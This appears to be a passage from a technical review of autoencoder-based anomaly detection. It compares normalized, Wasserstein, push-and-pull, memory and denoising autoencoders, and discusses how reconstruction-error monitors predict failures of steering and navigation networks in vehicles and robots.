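Suppose only four inputs are possible and $T = 1$. The training data consists of A and B in equal parts, and C and D are absent from it. An autoencoder reproduces A, B and C perfectly and D with an error of 3. The model then gives A, B and C a probability of 0.33 each and D 0.02. A third of the model's samples are C, so training raises the error of C. Once C also has an error of 3, A and B have a probability of 0.48 each, close to their share of the data.

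The linear autoencoder for the two thermometers cannot become such a model. Its error is zero along an endless line, so $\Omega$ is infinite.

The hard part is drawing the samples. Yoon and colleagues use Langevin sampling, which starts from some input and repeatedly takes a small step towards lower error, plus random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{\lambda}{T}\,\nabla_x \ell(x) + \sigma\varepsilon .$$

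After enough Langevin steps, a sample's starting point no longer matters, but training needs fresh samples at every update, which leaves time for only a few steps. Samples that start at training inputs therefore stay near them and miss distant inputs that the autoencoder also reproduces well. Yoon and colleagues instead start from the autoencoder's possible outputs. They search briefly through the codes for outputs that the autoencoder reproduces well, then refine these with Langevin steps in input space. Bouman and Heskes used a similar search to construct their misleading digits, but Yoon and colleagues train the autoencoder to raise its error on the inputs they find.

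In one test, each of the ten digits in turn served as the unfamiliar class and the other nine as familiar. All the autoencoders had the same architecture. The AUROC was:

| Training | Average of ten digits | Digit 1 unfamiliar | Digit 9 unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.677 | 0.131 | 0.537 |
| Normalized, samples start at training inputs | 0.679 | 0.098 | 0.500 |
| Normalized, samples start on the sheet | 0.955 | 0.919 | 0.934 |

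The gain disappears without the better starting points, so it comes from finding the blind spots, not just from the formula for $p(x)$. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested against house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.175 to 0.920.

Yoon and colleagues chose their settings using a separate set of unfamiliar images. They used plain grey pictures for the digit test and handwritten digits for the photograph test. This is fairer than using the test anomalies, but a developer still has to guess what kind of unfamiliar input to tune on.

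Since $\log p(x) = -\ell(x)/T - \log\Omega$, ranking inputs by reconstruction error is now the same as ranking them by likelihood, so the objections to likelihood also apply. Much like Zhang and colleagues, Yoon and colleagues avoid the dependence on coordinates by counting an input as unfamiliar only if the data distribution could never produce it. But this definition doesn't ensure that a trained model gives such inputs a low density. In the same test against house numbers, the likelihood of a variational autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.185. The normalized autoencoder may do better because its training searches for inputs with low errors, including plain images, and raises those errors directly.

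### Comparing the samples with the data

The normalized autoencoder is difficult to train. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration tried it on the top-quark jets for which an ordinary autoencoder did about as well as guessing. Training minimises the average error on the data minus the average error on the samples. Once the average error on the data has reached its minimum, the network can keep lowering the difference by raising the error on the samples. In the collaboration's runs, both errors eventually grew out of control.

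The collaboration then minimised $\log\cosh$ of the difference, which is lowest when the two averages are equal. This stopped the runaway growth, but after about 4,000 passes through the training data, detection began to worsen even though the two averages stayed equal.

The thermometer example shows how this can happen. The linear autoencoder reproduces both $(3,3)$ and $(100,100)$ with zero error, so average errors cannot be used to detect that some of the model's samples are at $(100,100)$. These samples do increase the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the samples would have to move to match the training data. If one sample in ten is at $(100,100)$, about 137 from the nearest training input, the Wasserstein distance is at least 13.7.

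In the experiment, this distance rose just as detection began to deteriorate, so the researchers could use it to decide when to stop training without any examples of dark-matter jets. They then made the distance the training objective. The new detector separated dark-matter jets from top-quark jets well under a range of assumptions about dark matter, and retraining from other random weights changed the AUROC by less than 0.02. It did equally well when every hidden layer was wider than the input, so the new objective made a bottleneck unnecessary.

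Computing the Wasserstein distance takes about 90 percent of the training time and can make training ten times slower, although scoring a new input takes no longer than before. The number of dimensions is a more serious problem. The error in estimating the distance from $n$ samples can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions. Halving this error could take 256 times as many samples with the eight numbers that describe a jet, and $2^{784}$ times as many with 784 pixels. The collaboration suggests averaging the distance over one-dimensional projections instead, but has tested the method only on jets.

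### Push and pull

Yamaç and colleagues avoid sampling from the model by altering familiar inputs. They take a familiar input $s$, alter it to get $\tilde s$, and pass $\tilde s$ through the autoencoder to get an output $\hat s$. With $d$ as a distance, the loss is

$$d(\hat s, s) + \max\big\{0,\ \alpha\, d(\tilde s, s) - d(\hat s, \tilde s)\big\}.$$

The first term pulls the output towards the original. The second pushes the output away from the altered input until the distance between them is $\alpha$ times the distance between the original and the altered input. Training adds this loss to the ordinary reconstruction error on unaltered inputs.

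Suppose the original is $(3,3)$ and the altered input is $(5,5)$, a distance of 2.83. With $\alpha = 1$, the linear autoencoder returns $(5,5)$ and each term of the loss is 2.83, while a network that returns $(3,3)$ has a loss of zero. With $\alpha = 0$ the push disappears, leaving a denoising autoencoder. In their main experiments, Yamaç and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2 or 3, and at these values an output can't both match the original and be as far from the altered input as the push requires. With $\alpha = 2$, every output on the line from $(3,3)$ to $(1,1)$ has the same loss of 2.83, so the loss no longer favours the original over the other points on that line. Detection still improved as $\alpha$ rose to these values, then levelled off.

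They tested the method with the digits 4, 5 and 7 as familiar:

| Network and training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Two middle units, ordinary training | 0.866 |
| Nine middle units, ordinary training | 0.893 |
| Nine middle units, denoising ($\alpha=0$) | 0.895 |
| Nine middle units, push and pull | 0.897 |
| The same, with a second autoencoder for the codes | 0.909 |
| The same, with a penalty that favours sparse codes | 0.928 |
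| The same, with parts of the images masked in training | 0.929 |

The larger code accounts for 0.027 of the total AUROC rise of 0.063, and push and pull in the outer autoencoder adds only 0.004. Most of the rest comes from the second autoencoder and the sparsity penalty, but the second autoencoder helps only if its training also uses push and pull. With ordinary training, it copies the codes and the AUROC stays at 0.893. The full method helped most where the ordinary autoencoder was weakest. With 1, 3 and 7 as the unfamiliar digits, the AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.82, while with 1 among the familiar digits it rose only from 0.91 to 0.92.

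On CIFAR-10, where each of the ten classes took a turn as the familiar one, the average AUROC was 71.7 percent, compared with 69.0 for the ordinary autoencoder and 69.3 with the push switched off. The researchers trained the network only on familiar images, but every 20 steps they tested it on a validation set that included anomalies, and they kept the version that did best. They did the same for the ordinary autoencoder, so the comparison is fair. A developer without labelled anomalies can expect lower figures from both.

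The method also depends on the alterations used in training. Yamaç and colleagues prove that the error is large for these altered inputs, but note that this guarantee is local. For photographs, they used artificial blur, sensor noise, resampling and compression. The detector also recognised rain and underwater haze, which were absent from its training, with average AUROCs of 0.958 and 0.985, compared with 0.440 and 0.295 for an ordinary autoencoder. However, where no matching clean photographs existed, they took clean ones from another collection, so differences in subject may explain some of the gain.

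For the mildest motion blur, the ordinary autoencoder did better, scoring 0.73 against 0.60. The new training also made the copies of clean photographs worse. With push and pull alone, their quality fell from 63.0 to 43.4 decibels, which means the squared error grew about 90-fold.

### Checking the code as well as the error

The linear autoencoder reproduces $(100,100)$ perfectly, but the code for this input is far larger than any in training. A monitor can detect this by measuring how far the code is from the average code, relative to the usual variation. For the thermometers, the coordinate along $(1,1)$ has a variance of 9. Squaring the coordinate and dividing by its variance gives $(x_1+x_2)^2/18$:

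| Input | Squared error | Squared code distance, scaled by variance |
|---|---|---|
| $(3,3)$, in the training set | 0 | 2 |
| $(1,-1)$, in the training set | 2 | 0 |
| $(3,-3)$, new | 18 | 0 |
| $(100,100)$, new | 0 | 2,222 |

The reconstruction error detects only the thermometers' disagreement, and the code distance detects only the fire. The code distance is the Mahalanobis distance applied to the code. It doesn't depend on the arbitrary matrix $C$ in Baldi and Hornik's theorem, because making all the codes ten times smaller also makes their variance a hundred times smaller.

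The monitor then has to combine two scores with different units. Orglmeister and colleagues rescale each score $\lambda$ with a low and a high percentile of its values on held-out familiar inputs,

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{\lambda - \lambda_{\text{low}}}{\lambda_{\text{high}} - \lambda_{\text{low}}},$$

and combine the two either by taking the larger one or by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If both rescaled scores are 0.9, the first rule gives 0.9 and the second 1.27. With a threshold of 1, only the second would raise an alarm. Their training also keeps the codes of each class near a prototype, but with a force that fades close to it. A constant force could collapse all the codes of a class into one point, and the decoder could then no longer reproduce the differences between its members.

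Distance from the average code fails when the familiar inputs form separate groups. In the heated-room example, the readings are always near $(-3,-3)$ or $(3,3)$, and the network's codes for them are about $-0.96$ and $0.96$, with an average of 0. The input $(0,0)$ never occurs, but it has a code of exactly 0 and an error of 0, so it looks more familiar than any real reading. Zong and colleagues (2018) fitted a mixture of several Gaussians to the codes, which can in principle assign low probability to codes between the groups. However, in Yoon and colleagues' test with held-out digits, that detector had an average AUROC of 0.423, worse than guessing.

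Bouman and Heskes make the more general objection that an encoder gives the same code to many inputs, so an anomaly can have the code of a normal input, particularly where the codes of two normal classes meet. A shared code does not necessarily cause a missed detection. In the table, $(3,-3)$ and $(1,-1)$ have the same code but very different errors. The monitor misses an anomaly only if the anomaly's code and error are both ordinary.

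How often that happens depends on the anomaly. In the two-score test by Yamaç and colleagues, the change to the code alone accounted for 81 percent of the detections of the digit 1. But most nines passed both checks, which supports Bouman and Heskes.

### Memory modules and fixed lists of codes

Another remedy prevents unusual codes from reaching the decoder. In 2019, Gong and colleagues added a memory, a list of codes $m_1, \dots, m_K$ that the network learns along with its weights. The encoder's code $z$ serves only to look up similar entries. The decoder receives a weighted average of them,

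$$\hat z = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i m_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

in which the entries most similar to $z$ have the largest weights and those with small weights drop out.

A weighted average cannot lie outside the range of the entries it averages. If the thermometer network's memory holds only the codes for $(-3,-3)$ and $(3,3)$, the output for $(100,100)$ is at most $(3,3)$, and the error is at least 18,818. But equal weights on the two entries would give $(0,0)$, so a memory prevents outputs far from the data better than it prevents outputs between groups. Dropping small weights doesn't prevent the $(0,0)$ output, because both weights are large.

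The memory also limits how well the network can reconstruct familiar inputs. Bouman and Heskes note that it severely weakens reconstruction and makes the network harder to train. In the comparison by Yamaç and colleagues, the memory network had an average AUROC of 58.5 percent on CIFAR-10, about ten points lower than that of their ordinary autoencoder, though the two networks may also differ in other ways.

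Quantized codes prevent averaging altogether, because the network replaces each code with the nearest entry in a fixed list before decoding. When one entry encodes the whole input, this is Baldi's autoencoder with real inputs and binary codes, which performs k-means clustering. The fixed list removes both the endless line and the path between two groups, but it also increases the errors on familiar inputs that fall between entries.

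Image networks usually choose one entry from the list for each region of the picture to avoid such coarse copies. With 64 regions and a list of 512 entries, the decoder can receive $512^{64} = 2^{576}$ combinations. Many of these may be unfamiliar arrangements of familiar parts, such as a digit made of ordinary strokes in the wrong places, and the list alone does not exclude them.

### What a denoising autoencoder learns

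Suppose a denoising autoencoder has to remove Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Many clean inputs $y$ could have produced a given noisy input $x$, and the output with the smallest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how likely each one is. More of these clean inputs lie on the side where the data are denser, so the network moves $x$ towards that side.

Let $p_\sigma$ be the density of the noisy inputs, which is the data density $p$ blurred by the noise distribution $N$. If $r(x)$ is the best output, differentiating $p_\sigma$ gives

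$$\nabla p_\sigma(x) = \int \frac{y-x}{\sigma^2}\,p(y)\,N(x-y)\,dy = \frac{r(x)-x}{\sigma^2}\,p_\sigma(x).$$

Dividing by $p_\sigma(x)$ turns this into

$$r(x) - x = \sigma^2\,\nabla\log p_\sigma(x).$$

The network's correction therefore points in the direction in which the log density rises fastest, and its length is proportional to the slope. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved that the correction divided by $\sigma^2$ approaches the slope of $\log p$ itself as the noise becomes small. They also proved the same limit for an autoencoder trained without noise but with a penalty for output that changes quickly with the input.

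This lets a linear autoencoder without a bottleneck detect the fire in the thermometer example. With a noise variance of 0.1, the best network shrinks its input by a fraction $0.1/9.1$ along $(1,1)$, where the readings vary a lot, and by $0.1/1.1$ along $(1,-1)$. The squared error between input and output is 0.002 for $(3,3)$ and 0.017 for $(1,-1)$, the two kinds of training input. It is 0.15 for $(3,-3)$ and 2.4 for $(100,100)$, so both anomalies now have larger errors than every training input.

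However, *Representation Learning* (2012) warns that a low error doesn't imply a high probability, because the slope is zero at the peaks of the density but can also be zero at its lowest points. In the heated room, the density has a valley at $(0,0)$, halfway between the two groups, where the pulls from both sides cancel, so a denoising autoencoder would leave that input unchanged. The size of the slope also doesn't always show how unlikely an input is. If the density falls off as $e^{-|x|}$, its logarithm has the same slope at 100 as at 3, and the two inputs get equally large corrections.

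Alain and Bengio point out that their result contradicts the reading of reconstruction error as an energy, meaning $-\log p$ up to a constant. The normalized autoencoder's training makes its error behave like an energy, so the result doesn't refute that method, but other autoencoders' errors don't automatically have this meaning. Adding up the corrections along a path between two inputs still gives an estimate of how much their log densities differ. That would reveal the valley at $(0,0)$, but the resulting score is again a likelihood.

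A more practical limitation is that the network trains only on inputs near the data. With a noise variance of 0.1, it would never receive anything like $(100,100)$. The linear network handles this input correctly because it applies the same linear map to every input, whereas a nonlinear network's output there could be anything. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, denoising raised the average AUROC for held-out digits from 0.677 to 0.731, but the AUROC for house numbers stayed at 0.175.

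Other kinds of damage can work better than Gaussian noise. Yamaç and colleagues cut patches out of handwritten digits, rotated them and pasted them back. Training an autoencoder to undo this damage raised the average AUROC from 0.947 to 0.985, with each digit in turn as the only familiar class. Displaced patches look like strokes in the wrong place, and digits also differ from one another in where their strokes are, so the gain probably depends on how closely the damage resembles the anomalies.

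### Diffusion models and repeated passes

A diffusion model is a denoising network trained on many levels of noise, from barely visible to overwhelming. Image generators use it to turn pure noise into a picture step by step. Graham and colleagues (2023) used one to detect inputs unlike the training data. They added different amounts of noise to an input, used the model to reconstruct the input each time, and combined the reconstruction errors.

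The noise replaces the bottleneck by destroying part of the information, so the model has to fill the gap with what it learned from familiar inputs. A developer can adjust the noise level without retraining. For the thermometers, noise with a variance of 1 makes the ideal network remove half of the deviation in $(3,-3)$ but only a tenth of that in $(3,3)$. With a variance of 9, it removes half of $(3,3)$ as well, and familiar inputs become hard to reproduce. Using several noise levels avoids choosing one in advance, but each level requires more passes through a large network, which is a disadvantage for a monitor that has to keep up with a camera.

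A monitor can also feed an autoencoder's output back in as a new input and measure how far the input has moved after several passes. In a linear autoencoder trained to its optimum, nothing changes after the first pass, but a nonlinear network's output can keep changing. The heated-room network turns equal readings of $m$ into $3\tanh(m/1.5)/\tanh(2)$. Starting from $(0.1, 0.1)$, successive passes give readings of about 0.21, 0.43, 0.86, 1.62, 2.47 and 2.89, and eventually 3. The squared error after one pass is only 0.02, but the squared distance from start to end is 16.8. Repeated passes can therefore detect inputs near $(0,0)$, the false match between the two groups. They cannot detect $(0,0)$ itself because it never moves, but a real reading would almost never be exactly zero.

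Repeated passes don't help the ReLU network that copies the diagonal detect a fire, because every pass returns $(100,100)$ unchanged. Repetition can also cause false alarms. If each pass moves inputs towards the densest point of their group, familiar inputs at the edge of the group end up far from where they started. Yamaç and colleagues consider a network ideal if a second pass does not change its output. With such a network, repetition adds nothing to the error from the first pass.

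### Results on shared tests

On tables of measurements, simple detectors are hard to beat. *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes, 2024) compared 33 detectors on 52 datasets. The extended isolation forest, which counts the random cuts needed to separate an input from the rest, did best overall. Distance to the nearest neighbours did best where anomalies were unusual only compared with nearby data. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested detectors on 57 datasets and found none of the unsupervised ones significantly better than the others. Both studies fitted the unsupervised detectors to data that still contained anomalies, which puts autoencoders at a disadvantage because they can learn to copy the anomalies.

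For images, the results of Yamaç and colleagues from September 2026 allow a comparison with detectors that learn to recognise transformations. Such a detector trains a classifier to tell how someone has rotated or shifted a familiar image, and it treats an image as unfamiliar if the classifier does badly on it. The average AUROCs, with one class familiar at a time, were:

| Detector | Clothing (FashionMNIST) | CIFAR-100 |
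|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.916 | 0.654 |
| Push and pull, with a second autoencoder | 0.949 | 0.689 |
| Recognising transformations | 0.935 | 0.787 |

On CIFAR-100, which has twenty broad categories, recognising transformations did better than the autoencoder for fifteen. With people as the familiar category, it reached 0.921, against 0.651 for the autoencoder. The autoencoder did better for fish, flowers, fruit and vegetables, insects, and household electrical devices. Many of these look natural at any angle, so a classifier would have trouble telling whether someone had rotated them. An average doesn't show how results vary by category, which matters to a developer with only one kind of familiar image.

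A deployed classifier also offers its own internal features. The nearest-neighbour detector compares an input's features with those of the training images, and needs no reconstruction. Orglmeister and colleagues compared their combination of code distance and reconstruction error with this and other detectors on OpenOOD, a public benchmark that divides unfamiliar images into those near to the training data and those far from it. They took the other detectors' AUROCs from the benchmark's 2022 release:

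| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Code distance and error | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis distance of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | near | 0.999 | 0.965 | 0.980 |
| Handwritten digits | far | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.800 | 0.905 | 0.665 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.906 | 0.928 | 0.888 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.653 | 0.799 | 0.514 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.742 | 0.822 | 0.701 |

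The autoencoder performs best on digits, but nearest neighbours outperforms it on photographs, by a wider margin when the unfamiliar images resemble the training images. Orglmeister and colleagues attribute the weaker results on photographs to the variety of the images and to their network's use of the same codes for classification and detection. Their network classified 48.8 percent of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 77.1 percent for the network used to compute the nearest-neighbour scores. Some of the gap in detection may therefore come from a better classifier rather than a better principle of detection. Classifier features also require labelled training data, which many applications of autoencoders lack.

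The order of the detectors can change with the unfamiliar images. Yoon and colleagues tested three detectors trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs against five kinds of unfamiliar image:

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary autoencoder | Likelihood from Glow | Normalized autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Faces | 0.655 | 0.419 | 0.887 |
| Clothing | 0.650 | 0.222 | 0.819 |
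| House numbers | 0.175 | 0.260 | 0.920 |
| Plain grey | 0.006 | 0.384 | 0.963 |

All three would score perfectly on a test with random noise. The ordinary autoencoder does better than Glow on faces and clothing, but worse on house numbers and plain grey images. The normalized autoencoder does better than both on all four kinds of picture other than noise, but its lead ranges from 0.17 for clothing to 0.66 for house numbers.

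## Monitoring deployed networks in vehicles, robots and instruments

The tests described so far measure how well a detector separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Someone who runs a car or a robot instead needs to know when the network that controls it is about to make a mistake. A warning about unfamiliar inputs meets that need only if premise 5 holds, that the task network is unreliable on such inputs.

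### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Training covers an input if the training distribution produces inputs like it often enough for a network to learn from them. This depends only on the data, so two networks trained on the same pictures have the same coverage. They can still make different mistakes. For a network that steers a car, there are four cases:

| | The steering is right | The steering is wrong |
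|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | a dry one-lane road like those in training | a tree's shadow that looks like the road's edge, though training included many shadows |
| Unfamiliar input | the same road with a new billboard beside it | a fork, after training on roads without forks |

A perfect novelty monitor would flag the billboard and the fork and accept the other two. The billboard alarm would be unnecessary, and the monitor would miss the mistake caused by the shadow.

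Coverage also differs from the system's operational design domain, the conditions it is meant to handle. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a network that recognises traffic signs in Europe. A rare European sign belongs to the domain but may have too few training images for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a sign with plenty of training images, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. An autoencoder trained on the same images might flag the rare sign as unfamiliar. It would probably reproduce the other sign well, so its reconstruction error would not reveal the network's mistake.

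### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should judge a monitor by the task network's errors. If $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer for the input $x$, the scope of a network $f$ is

$$\mathcal D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}.$$

An ideal monitor accepts every input in the scope and rejects all others, whether or not they resemble the training data.

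Part of their argument is that familiarity has no clear boundary. When they brightened the photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent on the originals to 80.4 percent at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2 percent at 3 and 37.9 percent at 4. Anyone testing a novelty detector on these pictures has to make an arbitrary choice about the factor at which they become unfamiliar.

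They also tested how much a perfect novelty detector would help by simulating one with two classifier designs on 27 collections of unfamiliar images. Even on collections of new kinds of object, which the classifier could only get wrong, the detector usually missed more than 7 percent of the classifier's errors, because those errors occurred on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, and it also rejected many images that the classifier got right. For example, with equal numbers of original photographs and photographs brightened by a factor of 3, the accuracies above imply that the detector would catch 88 percent of the errors, but that the classifier would have been right on 55 percent of the images it rejected.

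These shares depend heavily on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a new kind of object, and the classifier is wrong on 6.3 percent of the rest. It then makes about 63 errors on familiar images for every error on an unfamiliar one, so a perfect novelty detector would catch less than 2 percent of all errors. The detector could still be worth having if errors on unfamiliar images were much more dangerous.

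Nobody can label a network's errors at run time, since a car that already had the correct steering angle wouldn't need the network. Guérin and colleagues' proposal to monitor errors doesn't require such labels. They fit a monitor to the training data as usual, except that they leave out images the task network gets wrong (127 of 50,000 for one of their classifiers), and they use labels to test the monitor before deployment. With a simple monitor, leaving out these images raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 percent, while the share of rejections that were justified stayed at about 68 percent.

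The main advantage of novelty detection on a real road is that it needs no list of possible failures, whereas a labelled test contains errors only under conditions that somebody thought to include. A reasonable compromise is to build a novelty score and then check whether it predicts labelled failures, as Dean Pomerleau did with a steering network in the early 1990s.

### A steering network that reconstructed its own input

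Pomerleau's network chose a steering direction with 30 output units. He added 960 more, one for each pixel of the 30 by 32 camera image, and trained the network to reconstruct the image as well as steer. Both sets of outputs used the same small group of hidden units, so the reconstruction tested the code that the steering depended on, rather than the code of a separate autoencoder.

Training took about three minutes. A person drove between a quarter and half a mile while the network learned from several hundred images. On a new road, Pomerleau compared the image $I$ with its reconstruction $R$ by their correlation,

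$$\rho(I,R) = \frac{\overline{IR} - \bar I\,\bar R}{\sigma_I\,\sigma_R},$$

where bars denote averages over the pixels and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. His reconstruction error was $1-\rho$. Unlike squared error, it ignores differences in overall brightness and contrast, which varied even on familiar roads. If three pixels have values of 1, 2 and 3 and the network returns 2, 4 and 6, the error is zero.

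He tested the network, which had trained on one-lane roads, on a quarter of a mile of road that began as a single lane and became a two-lane street. He measured its steering error as the difference between the curve it output and the curve a person steered at the same point. The correlation between steering error and reconstruction error was 0.92. At a fork and on the two-lane road, the reconstruction was poor and the steering was wrong.

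This result supports premise 5, but it comes from one short drive with one large change, which can produce a high correlation without much agreement from moment to moment. If both errors jumped from $-1$ to $1$ halfway along the road, and otherwise varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, their correlation would be $1/1.09 \approx 0.92$, although neither error would predict the other within either half. Pomerleau's two curves looked nearly identical, so his errors probably agreed more closely than those in this example, but the correlation of 0.92 doesn't prove it.

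Pomerleau's car drove faster when the network reconstructed its input more accurately. A sharp rise in the reconstruction error near a junction marked on the map confirmed that the car had reached it. Pomerleau also trained separate networks for different kinds of road and ran them side by side, and the one with the lowest error steered. The test vehicle drove this way on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. Because each network's error is informative even without comparison to the others, the system could also detect when none of the networks suited the road.

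Pomerleau used Baldi and Hornik's theorem to explain the method. He acknowledged that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to his nonlinear units, but cited an experiment in which sigmoid autoencoders learned nearly the principal subspace. He also stressed that the network had few hidden units and trained on a narrow range of situations. Images of a single lane under similar conditions vary in only a few ways, so the hidden units didn't have to encode a second lane. Training on every kind of road would have made the network more useful but its reconstruction error less informative.

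Sharing the hidden units could make steering worse, because reconstruction forces them to encode details of the picture that don't matter for steering. Pomerleau had not seen this happen, and suggested using separate hidden units if it did. But he didn't know whether the reconstruction error would then still predict the steering error.

### A robot that slowed down in unfamiliar places

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used an autoencoder to choose between two ways of driving a robot. In familiar kinds of surroundings, the robot relied on a neural network, which let it drive 50 percent faster than a safe baseline policy. When the autoencoder indicated that the camera image was novel, the robot went back to the safe policy. It could then safely collect images of the new place for further training.

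With this design, a false alarm only slows the robot. A missed detection is more serious, because the robot keeps driving fast using the output of a network that was not trained on such places. The design also needs a fallback that is safe anywhere, which is easier to provide for a small robot than for a car on a motorway.

In *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Chen, Yoon and Shao (2020) argue that the autoencoder worked so well because of the robot's highly structured surroundings, which Richter and Roy had noted themselves. Real traffic, they add, is much more varied. This explanation agrees with Pomerleau's account of his own results.

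### SelfOracle

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) ran a larger test of whether reconstruction error predicts driving failures. Their monitor, SelfOracle, reconstructs images from a car's front camera and needs no access to the steering network. They fitted a gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers and has a long upper tail, to the errors from normal driving. They set the threshold so that a chosen share $\epsilon$ of this distribution lies above it. For one autoencoder, the fitted distribution had a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, giving a mean error of 0.038 and thresholds of 0.056 for $\epsilon = 5$ percent and 0.065 for 1 percent.

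A fitted curve can also give thresholds for rates too low to estimate by counting, such as one in 10,000. These thresholds depend on the curve being accurate far into its tail, where there are few data to check it.

The researchers trained three published steering networks in a driving simulator, on three tracks in normal conditions. They then added rain, snow, fog and a cycle of day and night, alone or combined, and recorded 72 simulations of two laps each. A detection counted only if the alarm came at least 50 frames, or more than four seconds, before the car crashed or left the road. Any alarm not followed by such a failure was false, even in heavy rain. The test therefore measured errors in driving, as Guérin and colleagues would later recommend, and not novelty. The totals for the three steering networks were:

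| Monitor | AUROC | Failures predicted, $\epsilon=5\%$ | False alarms in normal conditions, $\epsilon=5\%$ | Failures predicted, $\epsilon=1\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 77.0% | 4.6% | 55.9% |
| One hidden layer | 0.907 | 72.4% | 5.2% | 59.7% |
| Deep, fully connected | 0.911 | 55.9% | 4.5% | 11.0% |
| Convolutional | 0.864 | 3.6% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Prediction from earlier frames | 0.915 | 9.8% | 0% | 3.5% |
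| DeepRoad (distance to training images) | 0.799 | 32.7% | 5.4% | 20.9% |

The paper's introduction reports a detection rate of 77 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, but its results put the false-alarm rate at 4.6 percent. At the stricter setting, the false-alarm rate in normal conditions fell to 0.2 percent, and the variational autoencoder predicted 56 percent of the failures.

A high AUROC did not guarantee a useful monitor. The network that predicts each frame from earlier ones had the second-highest AUROC but warned of fewer than one failure in ten. It raised no false alarms, although the setting allowed 5 percent, so its threshold was too high. An autoencoder with one hidden layer did nearly as well as the variational autoencoder and needs less computation.

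In the altered conditions, the variational autoencoder's false-alarm rate rose to 11.9 percent, and only 28 percent of its alarms preceded a failure. Many of the other alarms probably came in unfamiliar weather that the car handled well. Unfamiliar weather made failures more likely but often didn't cause them, so Premise 5 held only as a tendency.

The simulator may also have made failures look easier to predict than they are. Fog and darkness change the whole image, which makes them easier to detect by reconstruction error, and their strength rose and fell gradually over a minute. The monitor did almost as well six seconds before a failure as it did closer to it. Stocco and colleagues warn that this may be due to the continuous bad weather on their tracks. An alarm might be a response to the fog rather than to any sign of the coming crash.

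*DeepGuard* (2021) applies the same pixel-by-pixel error as SelfOracle in another monitor for self-driving systems. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) compares measures of the driving network's own uncertainty with two baselines, SelfOracle and ThirdEye. ThirdEye scores maps of the image regions that the driving network attends to, using either their average or an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

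### Monitors that use the task network

A monitor that uses the task network's internal computations could, in principle, ignore an unusual billboard that doesn't affect the steering and still detect a shadow that causes a steering error. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trained a second network to predict the size of a steering network's error. The second network's predictions were more accurate from saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influenced the steering, than from the camera images.

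Chen and colleagues combined such a map with ten values from the steering network's last hidden layer. They trained their monitor to predict the difference between the network's steering angle and the human driver's, using recorded drives. They also trained it on images altered to mislead the steering network. In one example, changing each pixel by 0.001 moved the network's steering angle from the correct 0 degrees to 26 degrees. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the squared differences across the image's 9,600 pixels total only about 0.01, far too little for reconstruction error to reveal.

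An error predictor is itself a neural network trained on the available data, so its predictions may also be unreliable for inputs unlike that data. Training it on misleading images helps with that kind of alteration, but not necessarily with others.

Access to the inside of the network may not be necessary, either. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, trained monitors to predict large errors in two driving systems. One draws a map of the lanes around the car, and the other plans the car's path. The AUROCs were:

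| Information used by the monitor | Lane map | Planned path |
|---|---|---|
| Internal features | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| Outputs (for the path, also the car's motion and driving command) | 0.825 | 0.924 |

Adding the internal features to the outputs brought no statistically clear improvement. The internal features contain information about upcoming errors, but the outputs appear to contain most of it already. These monitors learned from labelled errors, so the results don't show how well they would work in conditions the labels didn't cover.

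### How many alarms are real

Besides the 18 false alarms a minute that a rate of 1 percent means at 30 pictures a second, it matters how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the monitor catches 90 percent of them. In a million inputs there are:

| | Number of inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 1,000 | 900 |
| Familiar | 999,000 | 9,990 |

About 8 percent of the alarms, 900 of 10,890, are for unfamiliar inputs. A smaller share may be for inputs that the task network gets wrong. To make half the alarms correct without losing any detections, the developer would have to lower the false-alarm rate to 0.09 percent, which would still produce between one and two false alarms a minute.

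Stocco and colleagues counted false alarms per window of about three seconds, not per frame. Their rate of 4.6 percent in normal conditions means roughly one false alarm a minute, and a driver would probably start to ignore such a monitor within a day. The stricter setting lowered the rate to 0.2 percent, or about one false alarm every 25 minutes.

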